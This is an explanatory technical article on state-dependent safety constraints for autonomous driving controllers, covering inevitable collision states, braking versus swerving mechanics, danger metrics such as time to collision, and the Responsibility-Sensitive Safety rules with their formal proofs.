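# State-dependent safety constraints for autonomous driving controllers

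## Why the same driving command can be safe or unsafe

An autonomous driving controller is the part of a self-driving system that turns information about the road into steering, accelerator and brake commands, often every tenth of a second. Whether a command is dangerous almost always depends on how fast the vehicle is going, what is near it and how much room it has left, so designers can't block dangerous commands with a fixed list. A state-dependent safety constraint is a limit on commands that changes with those conditions, such as a maximum acceleration that falls as the gap ahead shrinks.

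Turning the steering wheel sharply in a parked car only scrubs the tyres. In a moving car, the sideways acceleration at a given steering angle grows with the square of the speed, as long as the tyres grip. An angle that produces a comfortable 1.5 m/s² at 50 km/h would therefore require about 8.6 m/s² at 120 km/h, which is roughly the limit for tyres on dry asphalt. Even at 50 km/h, full lock requires far more grip than the tyres have, and at motorway speed a small, sudden turn of the wheel can make the car slide or enter the next lane.

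Gentle acceleration is harmless on a clear road at any ordinary speed. It is most dangerous when the car is stationary and someone has fallen next to the wheels, because the first metre of travel injures them however slowly the car moves. It is also dangerous on a city street when the car in front is slowing down. On a motorway, it is the right way to merge but becomes dangerous if brake lights come on ahead a few seconds later.

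Braking hard has no effect on a car that has already stopped. It is usually the best response at city speed, and on a motorway when traffic ahead stops. But it can cause a rear-end collision if another vehicle is following closely. In 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry after two motorcyclists ran into Zoox automated cars that had braked suddenly in front of them.

Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, consider three vehicles in a row. The front one makes an emergency stop, the last one brakes as hard as it can after a delay, and only the middle one can choose how hard to brake. If the middle vehicle brakes fully, it may cause a collision that gentler braking would have avoided. Suppose full braking would stop it 12 m short of the vehicle in front, but the vehicle behind would need another 8 m to avoid hitting it. If the middle vehicle brakes less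 hard and stops 10 m further on, all three stop with 2 m between each vehicle and the next.

Holding the brake is also a command, and it can be unsafe depending on where the car is. A car stopped in a live motorway lane is safe only if every approaching driver notices it in time, and a car stopped on a level crossing may be in the path of a train that cannot stop. In both places, the safe command is to drive away.

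### State, action and policy

The terms are easiest to define for car-following, in which a vehicle keeps its place behind another in the same lane. The ego vehicle is the one under control, and the lead vehicle is the one directly ahead of it. Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026), in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a car-following controller using recordings of highway traffic. Its state, meaning what the controller knows of the situation, consists of four numbers: the ego vehicle's speed, the speed difference between the two vehicles, the gap between their bumpers, and the time gap the ego vehicle should keep. Its action, the command it issues at one time step, is an acceleration between −4 and 2 m/s². The simulator then updates the speed and the gap, and the controller chooses again.

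A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state, and here it is a neural network. Kumar and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximise the total reward, a score given at each step. Their reward subtracts up to one point as a collision gets close and 50 points if one happens. Other terms favour the desired spacing and good fuel economy, and penalise speeding and jerky driving. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) gives the usual form of the objective, a sum of expected future rewards in which each later reward counts for a little less. A policy trained this way can accept a small penalty now for a larger reward later, so penalising danger discourages it but does not rule it out.

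The choice of state matters as much as the reward. None of the four numbers that Kumar and colleagues use as the state describes the vehicle behind, so their policy must brake the same way whether the road behind is empty or a motorcycle is three metres from the bumper. Wang and colleagues focus on the vehicle behind, and have the middle vehicle receive the follower's speed, distance and braking capacity by radio.

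### Colliding, doomed and merely badly driven

A controller has to distinguish three things that people call "unsafe" in everyday speech. An unsafe state, in the narrow sense, is one in which the vehicle is already touching something. An inevitable collision state is one from which every possible sequence of actions ends in a collision. An unsafe action takes the vehicle from a state where it can still avoid a collision to one where it cannot.

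The term "inevitable collision state" comes from robotics. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines it as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever path the robot follows, given the dynamics of the robot and of the obstacles, fixed or moving. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) gives the simple example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall. The vehicle has not yet hit the wall, but it can no longer avoid it. The mistake came earlier, when the road ahead may still have looked clear enough.

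LaValle adds that at low speed the region of inevitable collision almost coincides with the obstacle, and that it grows dramatically as speed rises. This holds for stationary obstacles. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, describes a stopped car that cannot avoid some kind of collision because it is waiting at a traffic signal with queued vehicles on all sides while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. The car on the level crossing is also stopped, but it can escape if it starts soon enough. If it must move 12 m to clear the rails and can accelerate at 2 m/s², it needs about 3.5 seconds. If it keeps its brakes on until the train is three seconds away, it enters an inevitable collision state while stationary.

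When a collision can no longer be prevented, the choice of action can still affect how bad it is. Wang and colleagues score harm by the square of the speed difference at impact, so their controller can still try to reduce harm in this state. But no action there is safe, so a constraint meant to prevent collisions has to take effect before the vehicle reaches that state.

Whether a collision is inevitable from a given state also depends on what other road users will do, which the controller does not know. In *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by working backwards from complete simulated trips. They replayed the other vehicles' paths and, at each moment, used an optimiser to search for any combination of braking and steering, within the grip of the tyres, that would have avoided those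 vehicles. Where it found none, they marked the collision as unavoidable. This method works well for judging warning systems after the fact. A controller on the road has no record of the next few seconds, so it must make an assumption, such as that others will carry on as they are or that they will do the worst they can. Goodall reports that even perfect sensing cannot guarantee safety among unpredictable road users.

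### The safe action set

The safe action set contains the actions that, taken in a given state, leave at least one way to avoid a collision, under stated assumptions about the vehicle and everyone else. If $A$ is the set of all commands and $f(s,a)$ the state that follows when the vehicle takes action $a$ in state $s$, then, provided nothing is hit during the step itself,

$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{a \in A : f(s,a) \text{ is not an inevitable collision state}\}.$$

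The set is a function of the state, and a toy example from LaValle's text shows how it shrinks. A vehicle moves along a line and can accelerate or brake at no more than 1 m/s², so from speed $v$ it needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop. Let it travel at 2 m/s towards a fixed obstacle, and let each command last half a second. An acceleration $a$ carries it $1 + a/8$ metres and leaves it at a speed of $2 + a/2$. It can still stop if the remaining distance is at least $(2 + a/2)^2/2$. Solving for $a$ at several distances gives this:

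| Distance to the obstacle | Safe accelerations for the next half second |
|---|---|
| 4.25 m or more | the whole range, −1 to 1 m/s² |
| 3 m | −1 to 0 m/s²: coast or brake |
| 2 m | −1 m/s² only |
| less than 2 m | none |

The speed is the same in every row. A command to accelerate at 0.5 m/s² is fine at five metres and fatal at three. (At two metres the vehicle stops just as it touches the obstacle, which counts here as a safe outcome.)

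Learned controllers commonly use a fixed acceleration range instead. Kumar and colleagues use −4 to 2 m/s² in every state. *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026) limits its car-following controller to between −5 and 5 m/s² and adds a discomfort penalty beyond 4 m/s². These limits reflect what a vehicle can do or what passengers will tolerate, not what is safe at a given moment, and both designs rely on the reward for collision avoidance.

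A fixed limit meant to improve safety can do harm. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary queue 50 m ahead must brake at a steady 4 m/s² to stop in time. If a rule caps braking at 3 m/s², the car hits the queue at 10 m/s. The rule puts the car in an inevitable collision state, even though harder braking would have avoided the collision. The same rule also allows the car to accelerate towards the queue, or to brake at 3 m/s² with a motorcycle right behind it. A lower limit would make it harder to stop before the queue, and a higher one would allow even harder braking in front of the motorcycle, so no single limit fixes both problems.

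The region of inevitable collision is much easier to define than to compute. LaValle notes that planning programs that search among sampled motions do not compute it because it is too complicated, and that there was at the time no practical way to determine accurately whether a state lies in it. The problem is easier for cars in lanes than for robots in general, but working systems still rely on approximations, usually starting from a few simple measures of how much room is left.

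### Braking margin, time headway and time to collision

The braking margin is the available gap minus the amount the gap shrinks while the ego vehicle brakes to a stop or to the speed of the vehicle ahead. For a stationary obstacle, that amount is the ego vehicle's stopping distance. A negative margin means that braking alone will not prevent contact.

Time headway is the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed. Many traffic codes use it implicitly. *Vehicle Following Distance Violation Detection with City Surveillance Cameras* (Dikilitaş and Sayar, 2026) points out that requiring the gap in metres to be at least half the speed in km/h amounts to requiring a time headway of at least 1.8 seconds.

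Time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. *New Algorithms for Computing the Time-to-Collision in Freeway Traffic Simulation Models* traces the idea to Hayward, who defined it as the time two vehicles would take to collide if they kept their present speed and path. When the ego vehicle is no faster than the one ahead, the gap is not closing, so time to collision has no finite value.

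Time headway and time to collision can rank two situations in opposite order. In the table below, cars A and B both travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h). Every vehicle brakes at 6 m/s², and A and B start braking one second late.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the lead vehicle | 30 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Gap | 15 m | 60 m |
| Time headway | 0.5 s | 2.0 s |
| Time to collision | none | 3.0 s |
| Braking margin if the lead vehicle keeps its speed | 15 m | about 7 m |
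| Braking margin if the lead vehicle brakes to a stop | −15 m | about −37 m |

Car A is following far too closely under the 1.8-second rule, but its time to collision is not a concern. Car B satisfies the rule, but its time to collision is only three seconds. Dikilitaş and Sayar cite Vogel's explanation that a short headway is a potential danger, which becomes real only if the vehicle ahead slows, while a short time to collision means a conflict is already under way. Short times to collision are much rarer in ordinary traffic. In 178 minutes of test video from a city road, with 5,939 vehicles, Dikilitaş and Sayar found too few of them to assess that criterion.

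The braking margin works better because it accounts for both speeds and the car's braking ability, but it requires an assumption about what the lead vehicle will do, and car A's margin is positive or negative depending on that assumption. Fixed thresholds on the other two measures have the same weakness as a fixed limit on braking. Yan and colleagues mention 1.5 seconds as an alarm level for time to collision in earlier work. At car B's closing speed of 20 m/s, that alarm would come with 30 m left, but the car would need 33 m to match the speed ahead by braking at 6 m/s², even with no delay. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the alarm would come with 7.5 m left, and the car would need only about 2 m.

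Mechanics and formal proofs help determine which actions are safe under given assumptions. Simulation experiments with learned controllers and recordings of human driving help test whether a policy can be made to keep to those actions. Controlled tests of whole vehicles and investigations of crashes on public roads show how complete systems behave when something unexpected is in the way.

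## When a vehicle can still stop or swerve

A vehicle approaching an obstacle can stop before reaching it or steer around it. Basic mechanics gives a first estimate of the distance each maneuver needs, and therefore of the states in which it is no longer possible. More detailed vehicle models correct that estimate, sometimes by a lot.

### Stopping distance

If a vehicle at speed $v$ carries on for a reaction time $\rho$ and then slows at a constant rate $b$, it stops after

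$$d = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The second term is the time needed to stop, $v/b$, multiplied by the average speed while stopping, $v/2$. With $\rho$ = 0.5 s and $b$ = 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the distance is about 4 m at 5 m/s, 22 m at 15 m/s and 71 m at 30 m/s. Most of this distance comes from reaction time at 5 m/s and from braking at 30 m/s. At 30 m/s, another 0.1 s of delay adds 3 m, while rain that cuts the deceleration to 5 m/s² adds 34 m.

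A controller can use this formula to calculate its braking margin to a stationary obstacle in one line of arithmetic. The main weakness is that the controller has to assume a value for $b$ before it brakes hard, because a vehicle can measure the road's grip directly only by using most of it.

### How speed limits the steering angle

When the front wheels turn by an angle $\delta$, a car whose axles are a distance $L$ apart follows a circle of radius $L/\tan\delta$. Going round a circle of radius $R$ at speed $v$ takes a sideways acceleration of $v^2/R$, so

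$$a_y = \frac{v^2 \tan\delta}{L}.$$

A car with a steering angle of $\delta$ = 5° and a wheelbase of $L$ = 2.8 m needs a lateral acceleration of 0.8 m/s² at 5 m/s, 7 m/s² at 15 m/s and 28 m/s² at 30 m/s to follow its turning circle. Tyres on a dry road can provide 8 or 9 m/s², so at 30 m/s the car slides instead of following the circle.

Solving for the angle gives a limit that a controller can recompute at every time step, $\delta_{\max} = \arctan(a_{\max}L/v^2)$. If the tyres can supply 8 m/s², the limit is 42° at 5 m/s, 5.7° at 15 m/s and 1.4° at 30 m/s. A fixed limit that is safe at 30 m/s would give the car a minimum turning radius of 112 m, far too wide for a street corner.

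The formula assumes that the car goes where its wheels point, but real tyres slip a little sideways even when they have grip to spare. *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (Kovaceva, Murgovski and colleagues, 2023) adds a term for this slip. With the mass and tyre stiffness of the paper's example car, 5° of steering produces a sideways acceleration of about 6 m/s² at 15 m/s and 16 m/s² at 30 m/s. The simple formula therefore overstates how sharply the car turns, but the conclusion stands because 16 m/s² is still more than the tyres can deliver. The paper's model also limits how quickly the wheels can be steered, and that limit falls with speed in the same way.

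### When swerving needs less room than braking

Suppose the car must move sideways by $w$ to clear a stationary obstacle, and that it can accelerate sideways at $a_y$. From $w = a_y t^2/2$, the move takes $\sqrt{2w/a_y}$ seconds, during which the car travels $v\sqrt{2w/a_y}$ metres forward. Braking takes $v^2/2b$ metres. (The reaction time adds $v\rho$ to both, so it drops out of the comparison.) The two distances are equal at

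$$v = 2b\sqrt{\frac{2w}{a_y}}.$$

For $w$ = 2 m, $a_y$ = 5 m/s² and $b$ = 8 m/s², braking needs less room than swerving below about 14 m/s (52 km/h) and more room above that speed.

Suppose that on a wet road $b$ falls to 5 m/s² and $a_y$ falls in the same proportion, to about 3.1 m/s². The crossover then drops to about 11 m/s. Lower grip favors swerving because braking distance is inversely proportional to grip, while swerving distance is inversely proportional only to the square root of grip. If the car uses all 5 m/s² of the remaining grip for steering, the crossover drops further, to about 9 m/s.

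| Speed | Braking, dry | Swerving, dry | Braking, wet | Swerving, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.6 m | 4.5 m | 2.5 m | 5.7 m |
| 15 m/s | 14 m | 13 m | 23 m | 17 m |
| 30 m/s | 56 m | 27 m | 90 m | 34 m |

Equivalently, braking avoids a collision if the time to collision is at least $v/2b$ when braking begins, so the required time rises with speed. The 2 m swerve needs 0.89 s on a dry road at any speed. If a lead vehicle is moving at constant speed, the closing speed replaces $v$ throughout.

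### What the formula leaves out

Sideways acceleration takes time to build up, because the wheels have to turn and the tyres have to develop force. Kovaceva and colleagues set a comfort limit of 5 m/s³ on the rate of build-up, so the car needs one second to reach 5 m/s². The 2 m swerve then takes 1.35 s. If braking still acted instantly, the crossover speed would rise from 14 to nearly 22 m/s. If deceleration also builds up gradually, at 10 m/s³, the crossover falls back to about 15 m/s. The crossover depends heavily on how quickly the steering and brakes respond, so 14 m/s is a poor choice for a fixed switching speed.

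A swerve also needs free space to the side. After moving 2 m sideways at a constant 5 m/s², the car has a sideways speed of about 4.5 m/s, and it needs another 2 m to cancel that speed at the same rate. The whole manoeuvre takes up 4 m of width, slightly more than a typical lane. If a vehicle occupies the next lane, or oncoming traffic is using it, braking may be the only option.

Nor are braking and steering independent. Each tyre has a single force to share between them, and engineers draw the limit as a friction circle:

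$$a_x^2 + a_y^2 \le a_{\max}^2,$$

where $a_x$ is the braking or forward acceleration. With 8 m/s² in total, a car that is cornering at 5 m/s² can still brake at 6.2 m/s², but a car braking at the full 8 m/s² has no grip left to steer with. Using both can beat using either alone. At 15 m/s, the 2 m swerve needs 13.4 m without braking and about 10.9 m if the car brakes with the grip left over.

Even a detailed model can misstate the friction a swerve needs. Kovaceva and colleagues calculate that friction limits their 5 m/s² swerve only when the coefficient of friction falls below about 0.285. This figure is too low because their bound allows each axle as much friction as the weight of the whole car would provide. The axles share that weight, so steady cornering at 5 m/s² needs a coefficient of at least 0.51. The error would matter on wet or icy roads, and the team leaves the influence of low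 friction to future work.

The formula also doesn't account for what happens when the manoeuvre fails, so a swerve that appears to need less distance than braking can be much more dangerous. Take a car at 20 m/s with a pedestrian 20 m ahead. Braking at once at 8 m/s² needs 25 m, so the car hits the pedestrian at about 9 m/s. The ideal swerve needs 18 m and misses. With the slower steering build-up, the swerve needs 27 m, and the car hits the pedestrian at 20 m/s. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (Porav and Newman, 2019) uses a formula fitted to German accident data that puts the pedestrian's risk of death at about 2% in the braking collision and 40% in the swerving one.

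Porav and Newman used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train two policies to brake and steer when impact was 0.25 to 1.5 seconds away. One learned from a fixed penalty for each person involved in a collision, and the other from estimated injuries. Both did better than braking in a straight line, the second more so, and the collision rate fell by up to 60%. This fits the mechanics, since at the hardest braking they allow, 9.8 m/s², braking alone can avoid a collision 1.5 seconds away at almost any speed they tested, but one 0.5 seconds away only below about 10 m/s. The task was easier than real driving, though, because the simulator labelled every pixel of the camera image, so the policies never had to cope with a pedestrian that the vision system had missed.

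Arab, Khaleghi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions*, would reserve evasive manoeuvres for cases where the ordinary fallback manoeuvre fails and a severe loss is otherwise certain. They argue that the outcome of an evasive manoeuvre is harder to predict. Their work is a hazard analysis without measurements, but the pedestrian example is consistent with their view.

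### Where avoidance is still comfortable

An emergency system that acts early annoys a driver who has the situation under control, but waiting until the last physically possible moment leaves no room for error. Kovaceva and colleagues look for the point in between, where the driver can no longer avoid a collision comfortably. They cap both braking and sideways acceleration at 5 m/s² and define the critical zone as the area where neither braking nor swerving within those caps can avoid the collision.

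The main example is a car at 90 km/h coming up behind a cyclist at 20 km/h. If the car must move 3.7 m sideways, steering has to start at least 35.7 m away, and if it must move 1.5 m, at least 26.3 m. Under the same limits, comfortable braking has to start about 43 m away. Between 43 and 36 m, a driver who needs the full 3.7 m can still comfortably steer round the cyclist but not brake. At 50 km/h, braking can start later than the 3.7 m swerve, at about 9 m instead of about 14 m.

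For a 3.7 m swerve at that closing speed, the simple formula gives 24 m, a third less than the detailed model. Most of the difference comes from the gradual build-up of sideways acceleration.

A vehicle that has entered the critical zone may still be able to avoid a collision. In the 90 km/h case, full braking at 8 m/s² takes about 24 m once the brakes are fully on, so a hard stop can still succeed at 35 m. The comfort boundary is a sensible point for a learned controller to start acting, but it is too strict to define the safe action set.

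Kovaceva and colleagues tested four vehicle models of increasing detail. The simplest treats the car as a point with no steering angle. If the front wheels start 2° in the wrong direction, as they might after an earlier manoeuvre, this model puts the last moment to steer around a cyclist up to 1.35 seconds too late. The state therefore has to include steering angle as well as speed and distance. The error is relative to the most detailed model, since there were no measurements from a real car. The calculations also assume a straight road, a free lane alongside, and a cyclist who holds a steady speed and line.

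### What human drivers choose

In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) try to reproduce how people avoid collisions. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to keep what it observes close to what it expects and prefers. The simulated driver prefers to keep its speed, stay in its lane, avoid harsh control inputs and, above all, not crash. It keeps its current plan until enough evidence builds up that the plan is going wrong, then compares a limited number of new ones.

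In one test, the lead vehicle brakes hard to a stop. At 15 m/s with a 1.5-second gap, the simulated driver typically only brakes. In one detailed example, it starts to slow down 1.4 seconds after the lead vehicle does. It takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, 0.6 to accumulate evidence and 0.2 to move a foot between pedals. At 25 m/s with a one-second gap, the simulated driver brakes and steers towards the opposite lane.

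Mechanics explains part of the difference. If both vehicles brake equally hard from the same speed, the gap shrinks by the distance the follower covers before it responds. A driver who takes 1.4 seconds to respond uses 21 m of the 22.5 m gap in the first case. In the second, a response time of one second would use up the whole gap. Speed cancels out, so braking prevents a collision as long as the time gap exceeds the response time.

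The model nevertheless swerves more at high speed whatever the gap, because it is then penalized more for losing that much speed than for leaving the lane. People may well behave this way, but a controller that copied this behavior would sometimes swerve when braking was enough. Schumann and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has yet tested the predicted pattern of braking and swerving on human drivers. The model's response times have better support, since they agree with a meta-analysis of earlier experiments. Schumann and colleagues tuned thirteen parameters by hand on two kinds of scenario, then kept them fixed for a third, at an intersection. There, the model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator.

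Braking can remove the option to swerve. Schumann and colleagues simulated an oncoming car drifting partly into the driver's lane, which most people avoid by steering slightly towards the shoulder. In one variant, they removed the build-up of evidence, so that the simulated driver reacted at once. It cautiously braked while the other car's path was still unclear and came to a stop. By the time the path was clear, the stationary car couldn't move sideways out of the way, and most of these runs ended in a collision.

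When the oncoming car headed straight for the driver, most people in the simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. When the model could compare ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52%. Versions of the model that predicted a single future path for the other car avoided every collision by steering towards the opposite lane. Schumann and colleagues point out that this worked only because of how the scenario unfolded. If the other car had turned back into its own lane, the same swerve could have caused a crash.

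### Finding the unavoidable moment in recorded trips

Recordings remove that uncertainty. Yan and colleagues search a replayed trip for escape paths, looking two seconds ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds. At each step, they approximate the friction circle with twelve straight-line limits and represent each vehicle's shape with three overlapping circles. A path counts as an escape if the ego vehicle's circles stay clear of the other vehicles' circles.

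If the search marks a collision as unavoidable, no controller could have escaped it, provided the assumed grip and shapes are right. The shapes are slightly too large, because the circles make a 2 m wide car 2.6 m wide, so the search can miss a tight escape. The two-second limit causes the opposite error. A car at 30 m/s needs 56 m to stop at 8 m/s², but covers only 44 m in the first two seconds of braking. With an obstacle 50 m ahead and no room to swerve, the search would find a clear two-second path and mark the collision as avoidable.

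Yan and colleagues used these moments to test three danger measures on 5,050 simulated motorway trips of 400 m, 50 of which ended in a crash. The first, time to collision, assumes that other vehicles will keep moving as they are. The PEGASUS Criticality Metric, from a German research project, makes the same assumption but measures how hard the ego vehicle must brake or steer to avoid them. MPrISM, which NHTSA proposed, assumes that one other vehicle moves as dangerously as it can while the ego vehicle takes the best evasive action.

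MPrISM caught the largest share of dangerous moments but generally raised more false alarms. In one trip, it predicted that a car in the next lane would steer into the ego vehicle, which was only overtaking it. In another, a car cut in more sharply than the PEGASUS metric allows for, and only MPrISM gave a warning in time. All three measures failed when two cars moved into the same lane at once. MPrISM predicted paths on which the cars overlapped, but it missed the collision because it represents each car as a single circle. Detecting the moment a collision becomes unavoidable was the easiest version of the test, and all three measures generally missed more cases when Yan and colleagues required a warning half a second or a second earlier.

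In the false-alarm results, any warning on a trip without a crash counts as false, even if the vehicles only just missed each other. One trip in a hundred ended in a crash, a far higher rate than in ordinary driving over 400 m, so a larger share of warnings would be false on real roads.

The method was also applied to one real crash, at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where an entering car failed to give way. MPrISM gave a warning 0.7 seconds before the collision became unavoidable, and the PEGASUS metric gave one 0.5 seconds before. Time to collision gave no warning because the entering car was not ahead in the same lane. A controller that takes 0.5 seconds to react would have had 0.2 seconds left after reacting to the MPrISM warning and none after reacting to the PEGASUS warning.

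## Safe-distance rules and their proofs

The danger measures that Yan and colleagues compared rest on different assumptions about what other vehicles will do next. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules, fixes those assumptions in advance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed RSS at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

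"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" (Shalev-Shwartz et al., 2017) seeks a proof of safety because it considers road testing a hopeless way to demonstrate it. By the paper's figures, human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a developer would need on the order of a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

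RSS expresses five pieces of ordinary driving advice mathematically. Drivers should not run into the vehicle in front, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way. They should take care where they cannot see far and prevent a crash if they can do so without causing another.

### The safe following distance

For the first rule, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a worst case. The lead vehicle suddenly brakes at up to $b_{\max}$. During the response time $\rho$, the ego vehicle does the most harmful thing it might plausibly be doing, which is to accelerate at $a$. It then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder until it stops. If the ego vehicle is travelling at $v$ and the lead vehicle at $v_f$, the smallest gap that prevents a collision is

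$$d_{\min} = \left[v\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+ ,$$

where the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The first two terms are the distance the ego vehicle covers during the response time. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last is the lead vehicle's own stopping distance, which reduces the gap needed because the lead vehicle keeps moving forward while it brakes.

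The table below uses $\rho$ = 0.5 s, $a$ = 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ = 4 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ = 8 m/s². The three accelerations match those in an example from earlier work that appears in Hasuo's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), but that example uses a response time of 0.3 s.

| Speed of both vehicles | Ego, during response | Ego, while braking | Lead, while braking | Safe distance | Time headway |
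|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0.3 m | 0.1 m | 0 m | 0.4 m | – |
| 5 m/s | 2.8 m | 4.5 m | 1.6 m | 5.7 m | 1.1 s |
| 15 m/s | 7.8 m | 32 m | 14 m | 26 m | 1.7 s |
| 30 m/s | 15 m | 120 m | 56 m | 79 m | 2.6 s |

The time headway required by the rule rises with speed, so no fixed headway matches the rule at every speed. A headway of 1.8 seconds is about right at 15 m/s, but at 30 m/s it leaves a gap that is 25 m too short.

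Much of the distance at high speed comes from the choice of $b_{\min}$, which Hasuo describes as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. If the ego vehicle can brake at 8 m/s², it needs only 19 m at 30 m/s, and the other 60 m is a reserve. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating near-collisions to test driving systems, similarly notes that the response time and the cautious braking values can overstate the distance a vehicle needs to avoid a collision.

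### What the controller may do

While the gap is at least $d_{\min}$, the controller may choose any acceleration between $-b_{\max}$ and $a$. When the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the situation counts as dangerous, and the controller must follow a "proper response". During the response time, the ego vehicle may still accelerate at up to $a$. After that, it must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the distance is safe again. If it stops before then, it must remain stopped until the distance is safe. The lead vehicle must brake no harder than $b_{\max}$.

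If both vehicles are travelling at 15 m/s with 30 m between them, the safe distance is 26 m, so the controller can choose its action freely. If the lead vehicle slows to 12 m/s while the gap is still 30 m, the safe distance rises to just under 31 m and the proper response begins. If the ego vehicle then holds its speed for its half-second response time and the lead vehicle stays at 12 m/s, about 0.15 seconds of braking at 4 m/s² restores the safe distance, because at this speed each 1 m/s the ego vehicle loses shortens the safe distance by more than 4 m.

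This is much cruder than the safe action set of the toy vehicle described earlier, which narrowed gradually as the obstacle came closer. Here the controller can use its full range of actions at 26 m, but at 25 m it must brake once the response time is over. A learned controller that drives near the boundary could switch back and forth between unrestricted driving and required braking.

Under RSS, the ego vehicle may brake as hard as $b_{\max}$, regardless of the vehicle behind it. A motorcyclist who runs into a car that brakes suddenly is therefore responsible, provided the car stayed within that limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring a front vehicle to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, but rejected the idea because the front vehicle might also have to brake for something ahead. On a road with parallel lanes, their rules let a controller calculate a separate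 acceleration limit for each surrounding vehicle and obey the lowest. The drawback is that RSS does not address the rear-end collisions that Wang and colleagues set out to prevent.

### Sideways and oncoming traffic

For two vehicles side by side, the worst case is that both accelerate towards each other at $a_{\text{lat}}$ during the response time and then cancel their sideways speed at $b_{\text{lat}}$. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are their sideways speeds towards each other at the start, the safe lateral distance is

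$$d_{\text{lat}} = \mu + \left[\sum_{i=1}^{2}\left(u_i\rho + \frac{a_{\text{lat}}\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(u_i + a_{\text{lat}}\rho)^2}{2b_{\text{lat}}}\right)\right]_+ .$$

The margin $\mu$ is the space that must remain at the end. With both accelerations at 1 m/s², a response time of 0.5 s and a margin of 0.1 m, two cars driving straight need 0.6 m between them. If one drifts towards the other at 1 m/s, they need 2.1 m.

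A situation is dangerous only if both the following distance and the lateral distance are too short, and the required response depends on which of them became too short last. Cars side by side on a motorway are always too close lengthwise, so they are in danger once the lateral distance also becomes too short, and each must then stop moving towards the other. If one car is following another in the same lane, they are always too close sideways, and the rear car must brake when the following distance becomes too short.

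Vehicles heading towards each other in one lane must both brake. If each is travelling at 15 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², they need about 80 m between them, three times the following distance at that speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the vehicle driving in the correct direction brake more gently than the other.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof for car following first considers a single emergency. When the gap equals $d_{\min}$, the lead vehicle starts to brake at $b_{\max}$, while the ego vehicle accelerates for the response time and then brakes at $b_{\min}$. Because $b_{\min}$ is smaller than $b_{\max}$, once the two speeds are equal, the lead vehicle is slower from then on and the gap can only shrink until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end, and $d_{\min}$ is just long enough to prevent an overlap at both moments. If the lead vehicle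 brakes less hard or the ego vehicle brakes harder, the gap is at least as large at every instant as in this emergency.

Induction extends the result to a whole trip. The ego vehicle starts moving from a stop only when the distance is safe. No collision can happen while the distance stays safe, because the gap must pass through the dangerous range before it reaches zero. If the gap enters that range, the proper response prevents a collision until the distance is safe again or the ego vehicle has stopped. In either case, the same argument then applies to the rest of the trip.

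Hasuo finds RSS attractive mainly because it reduces a question about the future to a condition that a controller can check from present speeds and positions. A controller that follows the rule does not have to search through future trajectories, as Yan and colleagues did with recorded trips. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show by induction that if every vehicle on a multi-lane road obeys the rules, no two will collide.

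### The machine-checked proof

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) checked the lengthwise rules with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine a computer's discrete decisions with continuous motion. A theorem prover accepts only steps that follow from its logic, which guards against missing cases that a person reading the proof could overlook.

They proved that two vehicles travelling in the same direction never collide if they start at a safe distance and keep to the rules, and they proved the same for vehicles that approach each other head-on. The results cover every controller that stays within the permitted accelerations, so they do not depend on how a particular neural network chooses among them. In the same-direction proof, the key step is to show that one inequality stays true throughout:

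$$x + \frac{v^2}{2b_{\min}} \le x_f + \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

where $x$ is the position of the ego vehicle's front end and $x_f$ that of the lead vehicle's rear end. In words, the point where the ego vehicle would stop never lies beyond the point where the lead vehicle would stop. Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the safe distance is minimal. If the vehicles start any closer, however slightly, some permitted behaviour leads to a collision.

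These results hold for a simple model of motion, in which a vehicle is a point on a line and reaches any commanded acceleration instantly. The model omits tyre friction, and Strauss and Mitsch explain that including it would rule out exact formulas for the motion and require harder methods of proof. They left the lateral rules for later work because sideways motion can reverse direction without the stop and gear change needed to switch between driving forwards and backwards.

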